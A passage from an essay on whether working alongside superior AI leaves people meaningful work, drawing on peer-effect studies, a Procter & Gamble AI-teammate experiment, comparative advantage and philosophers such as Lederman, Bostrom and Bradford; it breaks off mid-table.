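Mas and Moretti worked out why this didn't happen by looking at where the tills stood. A cashier worked harder when a fast colleague could see her, but a fast colleague who couldn't see her made no clear difference. The effect was also stronger between people who often shared shifts. Mas and Moretti conclude that the cause was social pressure. If fast cashiers had inspired people, anyone who could see one should have sped up, whether or not the fast cashier could see them. Slower cashiers responded most, and fast ones didn't slow down when they worked with slower ones.

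So the cashiers did more because someone whose opinion mattered to them was watching, which falls well short of the greatest thing in the world. If the researcher would be ashamed to coast in front of an able colleague but not in front of a machine, then only the part of the model that predicts coasting would apply to her.

A study on a tea estate in Malawi gives LeCun more support. Economists randomly assigned pickers to work near one another. The pickers work separately and are paid by the amount they pick, so a fast neighbour doesn't affect their pay. When nearby workers were 10% more able, a picker gathered only about 0.3% more tea. But when the economists offered pickers a choice of neighbours, most wanted a fast one, because it motivated them to work harder. People can apparently like working near someone better even when it barely raises their output.

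Cashiers and tea pickers learn little from a fast neighbour. *Is productivity contagious?*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2015, describes a study that separates learning from pressure. When a worker's network of colleagues became 10% more productive, her own output rose by 1.7%, which closely matches the supermarket result. The researchers attributed this to conformity. *Network Effects on Worker Productivity*, the full paper, also reports an experiment that assigned training at random. Untrained workers became more productive when they worked with trained ones, which the paper attributes to knowledge passing between them.

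In science, where knowledge matters more, the benefits of an able colleague should be larger. They are hard to measure because good scientists tend to choose each other as partners. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, got round this by studying sudden deaths, which end collaborations for reasons unrelated to how well they were going. Among 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, they found 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research. They then followed these scientists' co-authors in American medical schools, 5,267 pairs in all, and compared them with similar scientists whose own elite co-authors had lived.

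After the death, a co-author's quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average and didn't recover. For someone who would otherwise have published 50 more papers, that means three or four fewer. MIT News reports that the drop appeared only after several years.

Azoulay and colleagues infer that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, because the drop was largest among those who worked on the same topics as the star. Losing a friend who could get them grants and kind treatment from editors probably doesn't explain the drop, since the co-authors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency suffered no more than the others. There is also little sign that the co-authors suffered from losing a partner whose skills were hard to replace in the middle of a project. Close and recent collaborators did only slightly worse than people who had worked with the star long before, and the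 difference could have been chance.

Fabian Waldinger's studies of Nazi Germany suggest that very able scientists do a great deal for the students they teach but little for established colleagues who don't work with them. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some university departments lost their best people while others lost nobody. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts published about as much as before, even when their own department had lost outstanding scientists. *Quality Matters* (2010) found that when the quality of a mathematics faculty was one standard deviation higher, its doctoral students were 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors.

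Even among collaborators, a person's ability isn't enough to improve others' work. Alexander Oettl, in *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), measured how helpful immunologists were by counting how often other scientists thanked them in papers. Co-authors' work fell in quality after a helpful immunologist died, but it didn't change after the death of one who was highly productive but unhelpful.

LeCun is therefore right that abler people can help a person a lot, at least if they share what they know. But the average gains are modest, and even the largest are in output or career. The tea pickers' choice of neighbours is the only finding here that bears directly on pleasure.

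### When an abler person gets in the way

The people in these studies were mostly on the same side, but in a tournament the prize depends on rank, and a player who thinks she can't win has less reason to try. Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011) looked for this effect in professional golf during the years when Tiger Woods dominated it, comparing the same golfers' scores in tournaments with and without him. The better players needed about 0.8 more strokes per tournament when he played. The effect was larger when he was playing well and disappeared when he was in a slump.

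A good player needs around 280 strokes to complete four rounds, so 0.8 strokes is less than a third of one per cent. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later went back over the evidence, criticised Brown's statistical method, and concluded that the data don't show golfers playing worse against Woods. It still makes sense that a hopeless contest would discourage people, but the most famous example is in doubt.

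People sometimes mistreat a colleague they can't outperform. In *Victimization of High Performers* (2014), Eugene Kim and Theresa Glomb found that high performers were more often mistreated by their work group, and that envy helped explain it. The link was weaker in groups whose members identified strongly with the group. This is close to what Tesser's model of comparison predicts, since a colleague's success hurts less when people can feel it is partly their own. Gossip can't hurt a more able machine, but an envious group might well direct it at whichever member uses the machine best.

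An abler person can also do harm without rivalry or envy, by leaving less room for others. Azoulay and colleagues suggested from their results that when a star scientist dies and the circle around them shrinks, another circle might grow and slowly take its place. Azoulay later tested this on the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. As in the earlier study, the star's collaborators published less in the field after the death. But people who had never worked with the star published roughly 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

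Few of these stars had the power to block anyone's grants or papers directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the leader of the field. A star could therefore be generous, raise the output of everyone who worked with her, and still keep out people who would have done excellent work.

These studies all suggest that a researcher will gain from a brilliant colleague who explains her methods, puts the researcher's name on their joint papers and leaves the researcher a neighbouring problem to work on. An equally brilliant colleague who explains nothing, competes for the same grant and works on every interesting question in the field may only harm the researcher. It is hard to say how much each condition matters alone. The collaborators in Azoulay's study, for example, got both ideas and credit from their star, because co-authors share credit by definition.

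LeCun and Huang meet all of these conditions. Their staff share what they know, work for the same organisation, and can't simply take over their bosses' jobs, and the bosses get much of the credit. Both men probably do enjoy working with abler people, but they have done so under nearly the best conditions possible.

### An AI teammate at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), came closer to testing LeCun's comparison on AI itself. In the experiment, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real product problems in their own parts of the business. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI system based on GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then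 judged the proposals.

The figures below show how much better the proposals were than those of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Who did the work | Gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also did part of what a colleague from another department usually does. Without it, people from research and development tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial people commercial ones. With it, both groups proposed more balanced solutions.

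People who worked alone with AI also reported nearly half a standard deviation more excitement, energy and enthusiasm than people who worked alone without it, and pairs with AI reported a larger gain. Both groups with AI reported less anxiety and frustration. On these measures, people who worked alone with AI felt about as good as pairs without AI, or better.

This is the best evidence for LeCun so far, because it is about feelings and because the participants were directing a capable assistant, the relationship he has in mind. But it doesn't establish his claim. The experiment lasted only a day, so the tool's novelty may explain the participants' positive feelings. Nobody's job depended on the result. The AI was helpful and quick, but it wasn't a superior mind compared with experienced professionals. People who enjoy an assistant that fills gaps in their knowledge may feel differently about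 one whose work their suggestions can't improve.

Participants enjoyed working with the AI, but it made their human partners less important. The table also shows that once a person had AI, adding a human partner raised average quality only from 0.37 to 0.39. Pairs with AI did produce more of the very best proposals, so a company that wanted a few outstanding ideas would have a reason to keep the pairs, though one that wanted decent ideas at low cost might not.

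### Where a machine differs from a colleague

Even a perfect study of human colleagues would not be enough to establish LeCun's conclusion, because a superior machine would differ from a superior person in ways unrelated to intelligence. Some of these differences support his conclusion and others weaken it.

Able colleagues are scarce. Huang, the head of Nvidia, has sixty, but most people never have one. If machines can be copied cheaply, a nurse in a small town could have the sort of advice he gets, which strengthens LeCun's conclusion as far as help and learning go. Axios notes that AI may help beginners more than top performers, much as the slower cashiers gained most from working alongside fast ones. But scarcity also makes it safe to have a brilliant colleague. The dozen people better than the researcher have left her plenty to do because each can do only one person's work. A machine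 that can run in a thousand copies has no such limit. That weakens Huang's argument about feeling necessary, and it also matters for wages.

A human colleague also shares one's circumstances. She gets tired, waits for the same funding committee and has a bad year when her father is ill. Part of the pleasure of working together comes from sharing these things, such as when colleagues complain about the committee over lunch. Her success is also evidence of what the researcher might manage, because she achieved it while tired and raising two children. A machine shares none of these circumstances, so working with one is likely to be less rewarding. But it doesn't compete with the researcher for promotion, so much of the envy that Kim and Glomb describe would not arise. Granulo's studies of job loss also found that people feel less diminished by a robot than by another person.

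Colleagues who have worked together for years owe each other something. If the head of the laboratory wants to cut the researcher's post, an able colleague whom she once helped may speak up for her. A machine owes her nothing, and the company that supplies it has other customers, including her competitors. LeCun sees a version of this danger himself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he calls the concentration of power in a few companies' proprietary AI systems a much bigger danger than any other, and he wants AI systems to be open so that many different groups can build their own. That would help the researcher find an assistant that no single company controls, but it wouldn't make the assistant loyal. One advantage of the lack of obligation is that she can ask a machine the same basic question five times at midnight without trying anyone's patience or owing a favour. This supports LeCun's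 view as far as everyday help is concerned, but the lack of obligation counts against it when her interests are at stake, which is when a good colleague matters most.

A scientist who can't stand the star in her laboratory can also move to another laboratory or a neighbouring field. A machine is in one sense easier to leave, because she can close the program. But if every laboratory uses the same kind of machine and expects the speed that comes with it, changing jobs won't help, and she may fall behind if she closes the program. The machine also won't retire or die. The outsiders in Azoulay's later study did some of their best work after a star had gone, and if each machine is replaced by a better one, outsiders might never get that chance. LeCun could answer that those outsiders stayed away out of deference to a person, and that people may feel no such deference towards a machine and might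 even use it to challenge the human star. That is possible, but it would help them only if there are still questions the machine hasn't answered. On the whole this difference weakens LeCun's case, because he and Huang both describe arrangements that people were free to leave.

Finally, the able colleague was once a beginner. She remembers what confused her, and somebody else can follow the path she took. Nobody can follow a language model's path, because its training involves far too much text. In the same interview, LeCun estimates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. The system's skill is therefore almost no guide to what the researcher could achieve with practice. The system may still teach the researcher well, and Huang advises everyone to get an AI tutor, which he says has made him feel more confident about learning. The machine therefore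 supports LeCun's conclusion as a source of lessons, but not as an example to live up to.

Senior people also enjoy watching beginners improve. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compares scientists and AI systems to advisers and doctoral students, but he notes that students are supposed to become independent eventually, while he intends the machines to remain staff. An adviser who gives her machine the problems she would once have given to students may get better answers, and she will remain the boss. But a doctoral student who gets good problems can become, ten years later, the kind of abler colleague LeCun enjoys working with, and there will be fewer such colleagues if advisers stop giving students those problems.

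## Being useful when someone else could do it better

When an adviser gives her best problems to a machine, her student loses some of his training and learns that the laboratory can do without him. Many people would mind being dispensable even if their pay and prospects were safe, because they want their presence at work to make a difference to somebody.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, uses "service" to mean work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks service is good in itself, so looking after people makes a nurse's own life better, apart from what her care does for them. By contrast, he has come to value being the first to discover something only for what the discovery brings about. But in a post-instrumental world, where nobody's important needs depend on human work, the nurse could no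 longer provide service in this sense because no patients would need her.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek raised this worry in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the modern use of the word "robot". Domin, who manages the robot factory, promises that within ten years robots will produce so much of everything that poverty and degrading labour will end. His engineer, Alquist, answers that "there was something good in service and something great in humility". Ten years later the robots have killed everyone except Alquist, but his objection would apply even if Domin's promise had come true.

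The young Karl Marx had a grander version of this thought. According to Lederman, Marx's 1844 notebooks describe how people who produce things for one another come to recognise the other person in themselves, and so become fully self-conscious and fully human. This could never happen if machines met every need. But Marx didn't think every useful job had this effect. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, points out that Marx also described workers who felt at home only when they were not working. He seems to have cared whether workers had some control over their work or had it forced on them. On his argument, a nurse who runs her own ward therefore has more reason to regret automation than a man who minds a loom for twelve hours a day.

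### Narcissism and grief

Lederman thinks everyone should accept the pessimists' claim that the end of needed work would be a loss. But he rejects their further claim that nothing could make up for this loss, so that humanity would be worse off overall. He asks what could be more narcissistic than lamenting the end of other people's suffering, disease and need because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

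The charge of narcissism is fair against a doctor who would rather people stayed ill, but few doctors are like that. More often a doctor wants to be the one who cures them, and how selfish that is depends on how much it harms the patients. Suppose a machine cures 95 patients in every hundred and she cures 90. If she insists on treating a hundred people herself to make her life more meaningful, five more of them stay ill than if the machine had treated them. The charge gets stronger as the machine gets better. If she cures as many as the machine, her wish harms no patients, and it is hard to see what is narcissistic about it. Once disease has gone altogether, she has no patients to treat and can only feel regret, which harms nobody.

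Lederman calls that regret grief, which is a kinder name. He spent the first summer after ChatGPT's release in Sellero, his wife's parents' village in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. Chestnuts once fed the valley, and its dialects have separate words for them when they are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled. Behind the village, every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places, and some of them buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people grieve for what is going, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't always be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks his own feeling about work is most like theirs. A person can reasonably grieve for something even when she knows its loss is good on balance.

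Lederman doesn't think every lost skill deserves grief. William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician, calculated π to 707 places by hand but got almost the last 200 wrong. He then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers that a 1940s machine could have made in a day. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. The difference may be that the dialects belonged to a whole way of life, as work does for many professionals today.

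The comparison with Val Camonica makes the loss look gentler than it might be. The dialects faded over generations, and many of the young people who stopped speaking them had left for better lives. A worker whose occupation disappears in five years has neither that much time nor that choice. Lederman recognizes the problem of speed and doubts he could adapt, though he expects his children's generation to manage.

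### A robot that is the better parent

One person who read Lederman's essay before publication seemed to think he was a bit of an alien, because to them the only real source of meaning was family and friends, whom no machine would replace. Amodei would largely agree. But some of what people do for those they love is also work, and a machine might do it better.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks how people would live if superintelligent machines arrived safely and everyone used them well. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the two kinds of redundancy Bostrom finds in such a world. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all the jobs. Bostrom regards this as a relatively superficial problem, which people could solve by building a culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. In deep redundancy, machines are also better at almost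 everything people now do for themselves. Nobody has to exercise, because tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, and nobody has to study, because a machine can write a new language straight into the brain.

Deep redundancy threatens hobbies as well as jobs because people often have practical reasons for doing what they say they do for its own sake. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* reports Bostrom's view that many such activities lose their appeal when they no longer serve a practical purpose. If someone who loves cycling to work could stay fit without it, she might discover how much of her pleasure came from knowing it was good for her.

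Bostrom's hardest example is a robot that is a better parent. It is better than a mother at teaching her child to read, and it never loses patience. As Lederman sums up the argument, if you would snap at your child and the robot wouldn't, it would be selfish of you to get in the way. Chace, another reviewer, reports that even if parents kept the job, it would occupy only a small part of a life that medicine had made very long.

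Lederman doubts the argument about the better parent. He points out that much of caring for someone involves meeting small needs, unlike ending a mortal disease, and that the value people get from helping each other may outweigh the benefit of a robot doing it better. This is convincing when a father takes a minute longer than the robot to change a nappy, but less so when the robot would notice the first signs of meningitis and he wouldn't. Parents could reasonably change the nappies themselves and let the robot watch for meningitis, but they would then give up the part of the job where the child most needs someone.

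Bostrom is less willing to dismiss the parents than this suggests. When the interviewer in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) raises the case of the superior robot, Bostrom replies that relationships are one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. Continuing an existing relationship between two people has value, and replacing the parent with a robot would lose that value even if nobody could tell the difference. A robot could take over practical tasks such as washing a child's clothes, but it could not continue her relationship with her mother.

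Bostrom's argument gives people a way of being needed that doesn't depend on being good at anything, but it only protects relationships that already exist. If a robot took charge of a baby from birth, it would interrupt very little that the parents and child had built together. To defend parenting from the start, Bostrom would also have to say that it is good for such relationships to begin.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that people who have lost every useful role would fall short on the theory of Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, because Metz requires a person to produce some value in the world. But Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. This is close to Wolf's idea that a person can find meaning in honouring a valuable thing as well as in creating it. Bostrom adds that such lives could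 be full of pleasure and beauty, and that machines could set people absorbing challenges. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against the lost meaning, and so can't show that they would make up for it.

### What an hour of human work is worth

Economists' idea of comparative advantage gives a reason to doubt that machines would leave people with nothing useful to do, even if the machines were better at everything. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do by spending time on it. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to slower people, because every hour he spends on it is an hour away from football.

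The same reasoning applies to the researcher and her machine. Suppose each can either analyse tumour samples or give lessons to medical students, at the following rates.

| | Analyses in an hour | Lessons in an hour | Analyses given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Researcher | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is 100 times as fast as she is at analysis and 25 times as fast at teaching. But each lesson costs the machine two analyses and costs her only half of one, so she should teach. In an hour she gives two lessons, which would have taken the machine

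2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 hours

or not quite two and a half minutes. The machine can use that time to analyse four more samples. If she had analysed a sample herself, she would have saved it only 0.01 hours. The hospital gets more done with her than without her, and this would be true however fast the machine became, provided that it was still further ahead in analysis than in teaching and had other work waiting.

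Her wage is another matter. If the hospital can rent the machine for $10 an hour, it can buy her two lessons from the machine for

0.04 × $10 = $0.40

and it has no reason to pay her more than that. If the machine learns to teach twice as fast, the most she can earn falls to 20 cents. It may not even be worth employing her, since finding her a room and arranging her timetable could easily cost the hospital more than 40 cents an hour.

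To earn a decent wage of $20 an hour on these terms, she would need the machine to cost $500 an hour, which could happen if there were few machines and everyone wanted them. In Susskind's example, other people can make a living from knitting because there is only one Messi and his time is extremely expensive. But if companies can copy the machine cheaply, competition will push its price down towards the cost of chips and electricity, and the most she can earn will fall with it. A lesson would then cost only 20 cents, so her 40 cents would buy more teaching than it does today. It might not buy more housing, because cheaper lessons don't make land cheaper. Economists' models of very capable AI differ on wages. In some, wages fall to zero, and in others people do well because the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit them.

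Comparative advantage also doesn't make her effort necessary, even though it gives her something useful to do. If she is ill for a day and misses eight hours of teaching, the machine can give all 16 of her lessons in under 20 minutes. Her students would learn as much as before, and the hospital would lose 32 of the 2,400 analyses that the machine can do in a day.

The researcher might not mind that her contribution is small. Lederman says he is no star and works in a backwater of human thought, yet he feels part of humanity's effort to advance knowledge because he understands enough of what the others are doing. She could feel the same about her two lessons. But Lederman fears that machines would do work he couldn't follow at all, and that he would then lose that feeling even if they kept finding small jobs for him.

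### Where people might still want a person

Comparative advantage is one of three limits Susskind sees on how much work machines will take over. Another is that people may prefer that a human do some things. They may find a hand-made table beautiful because somebody made it, or admire an athlete for what she achieves as a human. A dying patient may want someone at her bedside who feels some of her suffering, which a machine that only recognises suffering can't do.

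These preferences help support wages, because a customer who wants a human won't accept a cheaper machine instead. If each of ten students would pay $2 more for a lesson from a person, the researcher's two lessons an hour are worth an extra $40, whatever the machine costs. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom names priests, politicians and prostitutes as workers people might still want to be human, even if a machine could do everything they do. Such work would also count as service in Lederman's sense, which includes meeting significant wants as well as needs.

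It is hard to say how long these preferences would last. Susskind doubts that people would keep choosing human doctors if machines became far better at diagnosis. Chace adds that if customers want a conscious practitioner, people will lose that advantage when conscious machines arrive. The researcher has a more immediate problem, because patients may want a person at the bedside, but hardly any of them care who discovered why their tumour resists a drug. She might have to take up a different kind of work to be wanted.

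Susskind's remaining limit is moral. Some people think that a human being ought to sentence a criminal or decide whether to fire a weapon. Those who think so because human judges make fewer mistakes will lose that reason if a machine becomes good enough. Others think that a person should answer to another person for such a decision, however well a machine might make it, and their reason could last much longer. It would keep some people necessary, though a judge who always accepts the machine's recommendation may not feel necessary.

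### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says he expects people to be busy rather than idle in the coming decades. He thinks they will have to rebuild nearly every institution, including governments, charities, film studios and AI companies themselves, which would be the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on. He expects this to leave them "drenched in meaning" and exhausted by it. He says the United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity, and he expects doing the same with AI to take less time than that but much more than a year or two, because people are slow to change.

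Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment, partly because of comparative advantage. He predicts many jobs gathering data for AI systems and taking part in experiments. Americans in particular might move abroad to help other countries adopt AI in a form those countries find acceptable. He expects people to have more leisure eventually, but many to work harder for now because the rewards for learning to use AI early are so large. He is 64 and doubts he will live to see the extra leisure.

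Tyler Cowen is gloomier about people like himself. He says the return to being an intellectual will fall because AI systems are already better at knowing things. He can rely on his reputation, but a student who wants to become the next Tyler Cowen will find it harder. He expects there to be fewer intellectuals, though each may matter more, and expects them to depend on companies, religious bodies, rich patrons or working spouses. He already writes less and makes about two and a half times as many appearances in person as he did before GPT-4. He also worries about the able, conventional graduates who go into law, finance and consulting, and guesses that two-thirds of them are "toast" over the next 20 to 25 years.

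Cowen is right that a long transition could leave people with a lot to do, even if machines could in principle do it better. For example, he thinks AI will eventually be better than people at arguing about where political authority should lie, but that people will insist on having that argument themselves. But he shows only that life will be busy and dramatic, and he moves too quickly from this to the conclusion that it will be meaningful. Someone who works late because she is frightened of falling behind may have no time to wonder about the meaning of her life, but that doesn't mean she has found it. His examples come mostly from people who are excited by each new model, and a consultant who loses his career in the transition may find it just as dramatic without finding it meaningful.

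By Sven Nyholm's test, it matters whether the tasks left to people are the meaningful ones, not just how many remain. He told Big Think about the DeepMind employee who sat at the board in 2016 and placed AlphaGo's stones. The program needed someone to do this because it had no arms, but he had no influence on how it played. He didn't have to play well or understand the moves, and nobody credits him with beating Lee Sedol. Some of the data-gathering that Cowen foresees may be like this. A former scientist who spends her days labelling images for a machine that does the science would still have a job, but without the part she cared about.

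### Whether people would miss their jobs

Most people aren't scientists, and many would be glad to hand over their jobs. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Lederman quotes, holds that "work is bad for most people most of the time" and that society should hurry to make humans obsolete in it. He objects partly to how employers organise work, ranking people and limiting what they may decide for themselves. He thinks people can also become excellent, help others, belong to a community and win respect without being paid, and would do so in their free time if they had more of it. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had left a factory job in Sichuan and cycled to Tibet, wrote a post praising "lying flat" that made him a hero to overworked young people in China. Lederman uses this case to remind pessimists how bad most jobs are.

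Surveys give Danaher some support. Susskind cites one from 17 rich countries in which only a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning. The rest may have found meaning in work too, since people answering an open question mention what comes to mind first, and work was still among the three most common answers in 12 of the countries. In Britain, almost 40% of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

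People who lose their jobs don't usually flourish in their free time. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s, after its flax mill had closed. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The villagers had more time to read but borrowed fewer library books. They also dropped out of political parties, and the men walked more slowly. Later studies found that unemployment makes people substantially less satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for the lost income.

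This is good evidence that losing a job hurts in a society where most people work but, as Susskind points out, weaker evidence about a society where almost nobody does. The unemployed of the 1930s were poor, and their neighbours expected respectable adults to have jobs. Ancient Greek philosophers, by contrast, looked down on manual work, and Plato wouldn't have let an artisan become a citizen. If people's feelings about work have changed that much, they could change again. So Danaher could be right about a workless society, even if its first members suffer much as the villagers did.

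### Meanings that people can't easily replace

*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) is about those first people, in the period when machines have taken many jobs but much of the population still works. Danaher and others reassure the unemployed that there are other sources of meaning, perhaps better ones. Scripter agrees that other sources exist but argues, for two reasons, that this doesn't settle the matter.

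In countries that treat a career as proof of merit, people who lose one may come to see themselves as failures or freeloaders. They also lose colleagues, routines and an organisation through which they could get things done. A hobby may be just as worthwhile in itself without providing any of this.

The second reason is that people can't transfer their commitments to something else just by deciding to. On the theories Scripter favours, a life gets its meaning from projects and commitments that a person has built up over years, until they are part of who she is. He gives the example of truckers whose lives on the road are central to their identity. If self-driving lorries arrive suddenly, the whole occupation disappears, so these drivers can't find the same life with another firm. Music and sport are rich sources of meaning, but a trucker of 55 may have neither the training nor the desire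 to take them up, and the habits that made him a good trucker may get in his way. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is much less worried. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, and that particular meanings are always fading as new ones replace them. He expects people could keep the company they enjoy at work without the tedium, perhaps in something like an improved village life.

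Both can be right, because Chapman is mostly describing what happens to a culture and Scripter what happens to a person. The truckers' grandchildren may find plenty to live for, but that may not help the truckers themselves. Scripter's argument means that the gains don't cancel the losses, since they often go to different people. It doesn't show that the losses outweigh the gains to everyone who hated their job, or that every such loss is permanent. He accepts that people can form new identities, though some never manage it.

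It also makes Nyholm's test harder to apply. A driver who has built his life around long-distance driving loses meaningful work when a machine takes it over, though an outsider might consider it a dull task that machines should do, and many drivers would agree. Comparative advantage raises the same difficulty for the researcher. It implies that she should teach, which is worthwhile, but she may have spent 25 years becoming someone who finds out why tumours resist drugs.

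Governments will have to decide what to offer such people. A basic income would replace their pay but not the other things they lost with their jobs. A guaranteed job might also restore their routine and colleagues, but a lorry driver who knows that the lorry could drive itself, and that the state pays him to sit in it, may still not feel needed. Susskind notes that the choice between the two policies depends on how much meaning policymakers think work provides.

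## Discovery and achievement when others get there first

The hospital researcher may want to find out why a tumour resists a drug even if nobody needs her to. If the machine finds out first, her loss depends on what she wanted from the discovery. She may have wanted to be first, to understand the tumour, to do something very difficult, or to see patients recover.

If a machine finds a cancer treatment before a researcher does, she loses the chance to be first. Patients still recover, perhaps sooner, but they don't owe their recovery to her. She can still understand the tumour if she can follow the machine's explanation. She can also leave the explanation unread and face the difficulty of solving the problem alone, but she no longer has a practical reason to.

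### Scott at the Pole

As a child, Lederman admired polar explorers as well as scientists. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dog sleds. Robert Falcon Scott gave up on his motor sledges, hauled his supplies the rest of the way by hand, and arrived a month later to find Amundsen's flag. Scott, who died on the way back, wrote that the Pole was an "awful place" and that he had reached it "without the reward of priority".

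Lederman fears that the exploration of ideas is coming to a similar end. If machines make all the discoveries worth making, people won't be able to devote their lives to discovery, and if discovery is valuable in its own right, nothing could repair the loss.

Lederman has come to think that discovery isn't valuable in its own right. His example is Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he relieved a great deal of suffering and the alien didn't. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy, people's understanding and solutions to practical problems.

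The example works because the alien told no one. If it had left instructions, doctors would have been using penicillin long before Fleming was born, and his experiments would have saved nobody. A machine that publishes its results is like an alien that leaves instructions. Lederman shows that being first has little value of its own, but a machine that makes a discovery first can also keep a later discoverer from making a difference. Wolf's scientist lost both priority and the chance to make a difference because a rival announced the breakthrough a few weeks earlier.

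Penicillin is also an easy case because it was so useful. If aliens had camped at the South Pole before humans existed, Amundsen's journey would have been just as hard, and most people would probably admire it just as much. The journey wasn't useful in the way penicillin was, so they presumably admire how hard it was and how well he did it. By that standard, Scott's march to the Pole was hardly worse than Amundsen's, however Scott felt when he saw Amundsen's flag there.

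Lederman's argument also applies to discoveries with no practical use, with understanding in place of lives saved. If an alien proved a theorem long ago and told no one, the first human to prove it still gives other mathematicians something new to understand, much as Fleming gave doctors something new to prescribe. But if the alien has published the proof, a mathematician who proves the theorem again adds nothing to what others can understand, and gains only her own understanding and the satisfaction of having proved it.

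Lederman thinks that understanding can be good in itself, at least when it concerns mathematics or the nature of our existence. He mentions a Buddhist text in which anyone who reaches understanding, however late, escapes suffering through it. But this hardly consoles him. "I was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it," he writes.

Karlan similarly argues in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* that the value of being the best Go player lies mostly in how well someone plays, not in where she ranks. If there were only five Go players in the universe and none had any talent, being the best of them would be worth very little. Karlan adds that being the fastest human sprinter is no less of an achievement because fighter jets are faster. This comparison is less comforting for discoverers. Sprinters can still race each other however fast jets are, but once a machine has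 published a proof, no person can be the one who settles the question.

### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement helps explain why people admire Amundsen. Bradford writes in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that leads to some product. Tying your shoelaces isn't an achievement for most people, but it may be for a man with one arm. Reaching the top of Everest is an achievement for a climber but not for a passenger in a helicopter. The product needn't be worth anything. Standing on a mountain, for example, has no value in itself.

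In Bradford's book, as Karlan describes it, a person acts competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about what they are doing. Requiring competence for achievement rules out people who succeed without knowing what they are doing, such as lottery winners, but it doesn't rule out all luck. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement although luck played a large part in it.

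Bradford argues that difficulty makes achievements valuable, even though people usually avoid it, because a person's good consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. A valuable product, such as a cure, makes the achievement more valuable.

On this theory, the researcher can keep much of what she had. People still climb mountains although helicopters exist, and bake bread when they could buy a better loaf. Bradford considers the objection that her view gives us a reason to wash our clothes by hand, since that is also difficult, and replies that we usually have more valuable achievements to pursue. The same could be said against a researcher who spends a year working out what a machine has already published while other tumours remain unexplained. But if the machine has explained them all,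 working out one of its explanations for herself may be among the most valuable achievements left to her. Bradford's theory therefore supports rediscovery more strongly as machines leave less to discover. But the researcher would not get the extra value that comes from curing someone.

### The achievement gap

Most scientists won't refuse help from AI, so a more pressing question is how much credit they deserve when they accept it. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography competition, then declined it because he had made his picture with AI. Tubali reports in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier* that Eldagsen thinks someone who relies on an image generator should get no credit as a photographer and is at most a "promptographer".

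John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this kind of loss an achievement gap. It opens when people can no longer achieve something in their work that they used to achieve. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, sets out the four things they consider in judging an achievement:

- the value of what the person produces
- how much she did to cause it
- what it cost her in effort and commitment
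- whether she did it voluntarily

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. They also think it matters whether a person directs the machine, maintains it or follows its orders.

A small proof shows how this works. Add up the odd numbers in order:

1 = 1

1 + 3 = 4

1 + 3 + 5 = 9

1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16

Every total so far is a square number. To prove that this goes on for ever, arrange n² dots in a square with n rows and n columns. The next larger square needs one more row of n dots, one more column of n dots, and a dot in the corner. That makes 2n + 1 new dots, which is exactly the next odd number:

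n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

So each odd number turns one square into the next.

If this were a hard, unsolved research problem, a mathematician and a machine could divide the work in three ways.

| Mathematician | Machine | Her credit |
|---|---|---|
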